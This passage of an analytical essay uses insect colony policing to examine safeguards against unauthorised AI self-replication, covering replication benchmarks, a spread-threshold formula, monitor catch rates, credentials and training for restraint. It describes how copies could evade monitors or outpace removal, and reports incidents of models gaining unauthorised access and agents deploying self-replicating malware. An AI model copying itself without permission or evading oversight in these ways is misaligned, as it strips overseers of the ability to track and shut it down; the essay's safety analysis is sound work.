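Even a small gain in colony output could favour workers losing their ovaries. Suppose a colony rears 1,000 young queens and males during its life, and its workers could add 50 sons after the queen's death. If every colony had that opportunity, and all offspring counted equally, selection would favour losing the ovaries if it raised the colony's earlier output by more than 5 per cent. If only one colony in ten was orphaned with enough workers left to rear the sons, a gain of more than 0.5 per cent would be enough. Colonies with several queens are less likely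 to lose them all, which might explain why the survey found less reproductive capacity in workers of species with more queens. Its other analyses gave conflicting results on whether the number of queens was a cause.

*Convergent eusocial evolution is based on a shared reproductive groundplan* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the queens from 27 pharaoh ant colonies, each with about 400 workers and 400 larvae. Colonies that lose their queens rear new queens and males from the remaining eggs and youngest larvae. But the workers laid no eggs, so the brood grew older over the next four weeks. Once that brood has matured, the workers cannot produce even a last batch of males.

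An orphaned pharaoh ant colony can therefore still have descendants if its workers raise new queens from the old queens' last brood while that brood is young. Its relative *Monomorium triviale*, whose workers are also completely sterile, may recover more easily because a replacement queen would not need to mate. Idogawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Comprehensive analysis of male-free reproduction in Monomorium triviale*, found no sperm in any of the wild queens they dissected and confirmed in the laboratory that unmated queens produce workers. The colony would still need a young female from the old queen's brood to develop into a new queen.

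## Can these mechanisms guide limits on copying among AI systems?

Pharaoh ant workers can never lay eggs because they have no ovaries. AI systems have no comparably permanent barrier to being copied. A language model consists mainly of a large file of numbers, called weights, which any computer with enough storage can copy exactly. Replicating an AI system means copying its weights to another machine or starting more instances of it. Safety researchers worry about systems that replicate themselves without permission because people cannot easily track down or shut off copies running in unknown places (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

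Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between AI systems would tend to favour selfish ones. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asked whether people and AI might become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as one unit, much as it acts on an insect colony. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, came closest to the question of copying by testing whether language models can reproduce and evolve. Sorting AI safeguards into incapacity, deterrence and self-restraint goes further than any of these papers, and is an interpretation of the insect evidence rather than an established method in AI safety.

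### What counts as a copy

People use "copying" for three different things, and different parties authorise them.

| Kind of copying | What it creates | Who authorises it today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Another file from which the model can run | The developer's staff, or anyone at all if the developer has published the weights |
| Starting an instance | Another running process | Whoever operates the computers, usually through automatic rules |
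| Launching a sub-agent | An instance with its own task | An AI agent, within limits set by a user or developer |

Companies closely guard the weights of their most capable models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI encrypts its weights and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. But other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and copy without approval.

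A company runs many instances of a model at once and starts more when demand rises, so a person rarely approves each one. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, may also divide its work among sub-agents. The user or developer permits this in advance, and the agent decides when to do it.

A ban on all copying would therefore make little sense, just as a honeybee colony could not survive if workers ate every egg. It matters more whether a copy can make further copies without permission. A honeybee worker's son eats some of the colony's food and then leaves, whereas a Cape bee worker's daughter can stay and lay eggs of her own. A sub-agent that stops when its task ends and cannot launch others is more like the son. It may waste resources or do damage, but it cannot start a growing population.

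### How long will incapacity last?

In 2025, AI systems could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves, but not all of them. In RepliBench (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately tested tasks including obtaining weights, acquiring computers and keeping copies running. It concluded that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. In *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) rated models separately on making a working copy and on keeping copies going. These models had trouble retaining information through long tasks and making decisions in groups.

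By the following spring, researchers had demonstrated the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an agent that broke into a test machine and installed a working copy of itself, which then did the same to another machine. The researchers also measured how often leading closed models could break in and install an open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for the earlier Opus 4. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent, and its predecessor GPT-5 in none. The closed models were installing another model's weights, so these results do not show that they could obtain their own.

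Size still limits how easily the most capable models can spread. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and models that large have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. Hintze likewise expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Small models fit on cheap hardware that nobody monitors, but they are less able to spread without help.

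Anthropic researchers have measured how far small models are from overcoming this. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate trial, Nolan reports, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran slowly.

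The researchers also built a simulated network of eight machines and told models to spread through it. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the models, that the models had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a forecast for well-secured networks, but they do not undermine the comparison between models, because the smaller ones failed under the same easy conditions.

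Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, but progress may be faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. At double the rate, a gap that would have taken a year to close takes six months, and the plausible range implies four to about nine months. The estimate concerns general ability at one company, so small open-weight models may improve faster or more slowly. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence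 that METR found most informative.

Current judgements that AI is safe depend largely on its limited abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

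A judgement that risk is low because AI systems have limited abilities needs frequent renewal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for the next few months.

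Developers can also make a model incapable of some actions by restricting what it can reach. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI restricted access in this way after a series of incidents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

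This incapacity lasts only as long as the isolation does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. An isolated model is therefore less like a pharaoh ant worker than a honeybee worker, whose ovaries can become active when conditions change.

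### When would copies spread?

If some copying becomes possible, the next question is how much of it overseers have to stop. Suppose that each copy makes *m* attempts to produce another, and that overseers remove a share *P* of the resulting copies before those can make attempts of their own. Each copy then leaves *m*(1 − *P*) successors on average, and the number of copies grows if

*m*(1 − *P*) > 1

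Policing in honeybees is 98.4 per cent effective, measured by how rarely workers' eggs survive compared with the queen's. If overseers removed that share of AI copies, each copy would have to make more than 62 attempts to copy itself for the population to grow, because on average more than one of its copies must survive. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to decide whether an infection will spread.

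| Share of copies removed, *P* | Attempts per copy needed for growth |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 5 |
| 98.4% | More than 62 |
| 99.9% | More than 1,000 |

The figure of 80 per cent is based on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of that work, gives a catch rate of more than 80 per cent for monitors in artificial scenarios. It also says the agents could plausibly have started small deployments outside their company's control, but not made them very robust. The artificial scenarios did not specifically measure the removal of copies, so the true value of *P* could be quite different.

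Near the threshold, a small change in *P* makes a large difference. If each copy makes 100 attempts and overseers remove 98.4 per cent of the results, each copy leaves 1.6 successors on average, and a single copy has about 110 descendants in the tenth generation. If overseers remove 99.2 per cent, each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, and the tenth generation contains an average of about 0.1 copies, so most such outbreaks have ended by then. Even with an average of 1.6 successors, about 35 per cent of outbreaks that begin with one copy would die out by chance, provided that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

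How fast the copies spread depends on how long each generation takes. Zhou and Freeman expect that a population of small models on household devices might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Overseers would have some time to respond, but only if they noticed the first copies.

It also matters what overseers do with the parent. The formula assumes that they delete the new copy and leave its parent running, as honeybee workers eat an egg and mostly leave the layer unharmed. Suppose instead that every removed copy leads them straight to the parent, and they stop that as well. The parent succeeds with probability 1 − *P* at each attempt and makes no more attempts after its first failure. On average, it leaves at most

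(1 − *P*)/*P*

successors, however many attempts it could otherwise have made. This is below one whenever *P* is above 50 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is only 0.25. Tracing copies back to their source may therefore achieve more than a further improvement in finding them. The workers of the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* do something similar when they seize a challenger herself. In practice, though, tracing takes time, and an attempt that fails because the target machine has too little memory may reveal nothing about where it came from.

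The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful for AI. Honeybee workers differ from one another, and the police judge their eggs one at a time. Copies of the same model, given similar instructions, are likely to try similar things. An average removal rate of 98.4 per cent could mean that overseers stop nearly every attempt of every kind, or that they stop most kinds completely and miss one. The average would be the same in both cases, but in the second the copies could spread in the way that overseers miss.

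### Does removing copies discourage copying?

Eating a worker's egg removes her offspring at once and, over many generations, favours workers that do not try to lay. Deleting an AI system's copy has the same immediate effect, since a deleted copy can do nothing more, whatever led to the copying. The slower effect on the tendency to reproduce mostly does not carry over to AI.

Selection can favor restraint only if some workers are less likely to lay eggs than others and their offspring inherit that tendency. Hintze points out that exact copies of a model's weights do not vary, so a population of them cannot evolve. Deleting 1,000 copies would leave the survivors as likely to copy themselves as before.

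Models that vary can evolve, at least on a very small scale. Hintze worked with models of up to about 1.2 million parameters. Each model writes out a program that, when run, trains the next model to write out the same program. In one lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring wrote the same program as their parent. All the altered programs failed, because almost any change broke the code. Hintze then added text that the computer ignores. A change in this text did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the altered model inherited it.

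Even where copies vary, removing some of them does not necessarily favour restraint in copying. If overseers delete only the copies they find, the lineages hardest to find will leave the most descendants. Honeybee policing creates the same pressure, and some anarchic workers lay eggs that seem to carry the queen's mark. Hintze finds it technically and economically infeasible, for now, for a large language model to reproduce by training its offspring, so this kind of evolution is not yet an urgent problem for the most capable systems.

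Exact copies of a model can inherit notes as well as weights. When small models in Anthropic's experiments left notes for later copies of themselves, Nolan reports, their success at one of the steps rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This improvement did not require any change to the weights. A population of identical models might therefore adapt to removal through their notes, much faster than insects could through genes. If overseers delete a copy but leave its notes behind, later copies can still inherit them.

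Training is a more promising substitute for natural selection. Developers can penalise attempts at unauthorised copying, which changes the model's weights so that such attempts become less common. But developers can penalise only the attempts they detect, so training may also teach a model to avoid detection. Cotra makes the related point that when a model scores well on a test of whether it behaves as intended, it is hard to know whether the model has changed lastingly or has learned to do well on the test.

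An AI system could also refrain from copying itself because it predicts that the copy would fail. This is deterrence in the everyday sense, unlike the honeybee's, and it would work only if a failed attempt set back the system's goal. Suppose that a successful copy would advance that goal by *b*, that each attempt sets it back by *c*, and that *P* is the chance that a copy is removed. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − *P*)*b* is greater than *c*. When *c* is close to zero, removal has to be almost perfect to discourage an attempt. In the honeybee model, laying eggs reduces the work done for the colony, and even so policing would have to be 99.8 per cent effective to deter every worker. Stopping the parent system would increase *c*, but only if its goal depends on its continuing to run.

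Prediction also depends on accurate information. In the four security incidents that Anthropic described, Claude had been given false information about where it was operating. A model that treats its environment as a simulation has less reason to predict real consequences.

### What could serve as an egg mark?

Workers can police eggs only because the queen's eggs differ from their own in some way they can detect. Copies of a weight file, however, are identical, so inspecting the weights can show which model a copy belongs to, but not whether anyone authorised it.

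A mark for AI systems would therefore have to record where a copy came from instead of what it contains. The operator could issue each authorised instance a digital credential, which machines would check before running the instance. Monitors could also compare the running instances with a list of approved ones. Sub-agents would need a credential linked to their parent's, so that stopping the parent could stop them too. These suggestions are based on an analogy with the egg mark, and whether they would work depends on engineering details that insect research does not cover.

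The comparison helps show what makes a mark reliable. In common wasps, the hormone that governs egg-laying also affects the mark on the eggs, so a worker with low fertility cannot easily produce it. AI models have no such biological link between a credential and permission to copy. The credential would be only as trustworthy as the system that issues it, and the models should have no control over that system.

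Another difficulty is that checks can stop authorised instances by mistake, just as honeybee workers can destroy more of the queen's eggs than of one another's. Suppose that a company starts a million authorised instances a day and that ten unauthorised ones appear among them. A check that wrongly stops one authorised instance in 1,000 would stop 1,000 of them while catching at most ten unauthorised ones. The company might accept this if stopped instances are easy to restart, just as the bees can tolerate errors because the queen refills most of the emptied cells.

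Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how large the real numbers can be. The company scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 records had found only three because it missed a set of records that also involved internet access.

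Using Claude to review the records resembles worker policing in one respect. AI monitors can read millions of records, far more than people can, just as honeybee workers can inspect more of the colony's brood than the queen can. But honeybee workers gain from policing, whereas an AI monitor does its job only as well as its developers have trained it to. A monitor with the same weights as the models it watches may also share their faults.

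A mark is useful only where somebody checks for it. Nobody supervises the software on most household devices, and a population that spread across them could not be switched off from any central point, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic advises strengthening the security of such systems. This again relies on incapacity, because policing would be very difficult.

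### Would a system refrain if nobody stopped it?

Biologists estimate how much of workers' restraint depends on policing by studying queenless colonies, where policing stops. AI researchers can try a similar test by giving a model the means and opportunity to copy itself inside a contained environment, without asking it to.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) took this approach. Agents ran a service on a real computer cluster, and the researchers tested whether heavy demand or a shortage of resources would lead them to start copies of themselves. The instructions did not mention replication, so this is closer to a test of self-restraint than experiments that tell a model to replicate, which measure only its ability to do so.

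Its results are hard to interpret, though. Starting more instances is often the right response to heavy demand, and engineers set up software to do this. An agent that copies itself in this situation may just be trying to keep the service running. The researchers would learn more by varying the permissions to see whether agents still made copies when they knew they weren't allowed to.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Experiments on queenless insect colonies avoid this problem because the queen's absence is real, not simulated.

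Evidence on whether training can produce general restraint is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although this task was very different from the test, which used fictional dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Documents explaining how Claude should act and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not improve results in separate audits.

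Teaching models reasons and general principles produced the more encouraging results. These show that some methods can carry over to some new situations, but they do not show that developers can rely on this. Training meant to shape a model's character might still change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results also do not show whether the improvement would extend to unauthorised copying, particularly when copying would make an agent's task easier.

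An insect's self-restraint is more stable than an AI system's, because selection maintains it as long as the benefits to relatives do not change. Nothing comparable maintains a trained disposition. Further training for another purpose might weaken it, and developers would have to test for it again with each new model.

### The case for combining all three

The honeybee queen's near-monopoly on reproduction has several causes. Workers cannot mate, few of them lay eggs while the queen is present, and other workers eat nearly all the eggs those few lay. If the workers' restraint failed, policing would still remove most of their eggs, which is roughly how workers' sons stay rare in species where more workers lay.

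The spread formula shows why the same approach could work for AI. Let *a* be the share of copies that try to replicate and *s* the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody interfered. The number of successors per copy is then

*a* × *m* × *s* × (1 − *P*)

Self-restraint lowers *a*, incapacity lowers *s*, and policing raises *P*. With 100 attempts per copy and a *P* of 98.4 per cent, each copy leaves 1.6 successors on average if all copies try and every attempt would succeed without policing. If only half of the copies try, and only half of their attempts would succeed without policing, the average falls to 0.4 and the population soon disappears instead of growing.

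Developers already combine safeguards in this way, though they do not use these terms. OpenAI describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment before staff use them, and monitoring them afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions.

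However, multiplying the factors is justified only if they do not all fail together. A more capable model may be better at each step of replication, at escaping notice and at recognising tests. One improvement in ability would then raise *s*, lower *P*, and make estimates of *a* less reliable. METR's review suggests that this is a practical concern. If limited ability was the main reason the risk was low in July 2026, the other safeguards had not yet been shown to keep it low on their own.

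### Where the comparison fails

Relatedness is the basis of most explanations of conflict in insect colonies, and it has no real equivalent in AI. Training, not kin selection, produced today's language models, and it rewards whatever behaviour the developers choose to reward. So although copies of a model have identical weights, we cannot give them a relatedness of one and predict that they will cooperate completely.

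Instances of a model with identical weights can also have different goals, since they can receive opposing instructions and work against each other. The SecurityWeek headline *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes what happened in one of Anthropic's tests of how agents interact. Conflict can therefore lead to replication without any agent having a general drive to reproduce. An insect worker's interest in breeding lasts all her life, but an AI agent's reason for making a copy may come from a single task and end with it.

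Even if the copies did share a goal, that would not necessarily help the people overseeing them. The Cape bee parasites are nearly identical to one another genetically, yet they destroy the host colonies they enter.

People and companies also oversee AI systems from outside, with powers that honeybee workers lack. They can sometimes redesign the systems, read records of what they have done, and stop them all at once, so an insect colony may give too pessimistic a picture of how well control could work. But honeybee workers police because it benefits them, and selection has had millions of years to remove colonies that policed badly. A company may lose money by halting a model, and a rule that has never been seriously tested may have unnoticed faults.

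For some purposes, the biology may add little. Engineers already isolate computer systems, check credentials and combine several safeguards, and they know that an infection spreads when each case causes more than one other. The insect evidence is most useful for distinguishing limits on copying that look alike from outside. A low number of copies might mean that systems cannot copy themselves, that overseers remove the copies, or that the systems are not inclined to make them, and each of these limits would fail for a different reason. The evidence is least useful for predicting how much restraint a given amount of policing will produce, because the models that predict this for insects depend on relatedness, lost labour and many generations of selection.

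A queen's monopoly also shows the danger of depending on one controller. When she dies, policing usually breaks down within weeks. Some ant queens take over another colony by turning its workers against the resident queen. In AI, anyone who gained control of the system that authorises copies could make harmful copies look legitimate, and every check that relied on its approval would accept them.

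Requiring several people to approve sensitive actions reduces this danger, as long as they do not all rely on the same information or answer to the same person. Outside review can help for the same reason, but its value depends on its independence. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. For the assessment published in November, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether this affected its conclusions.
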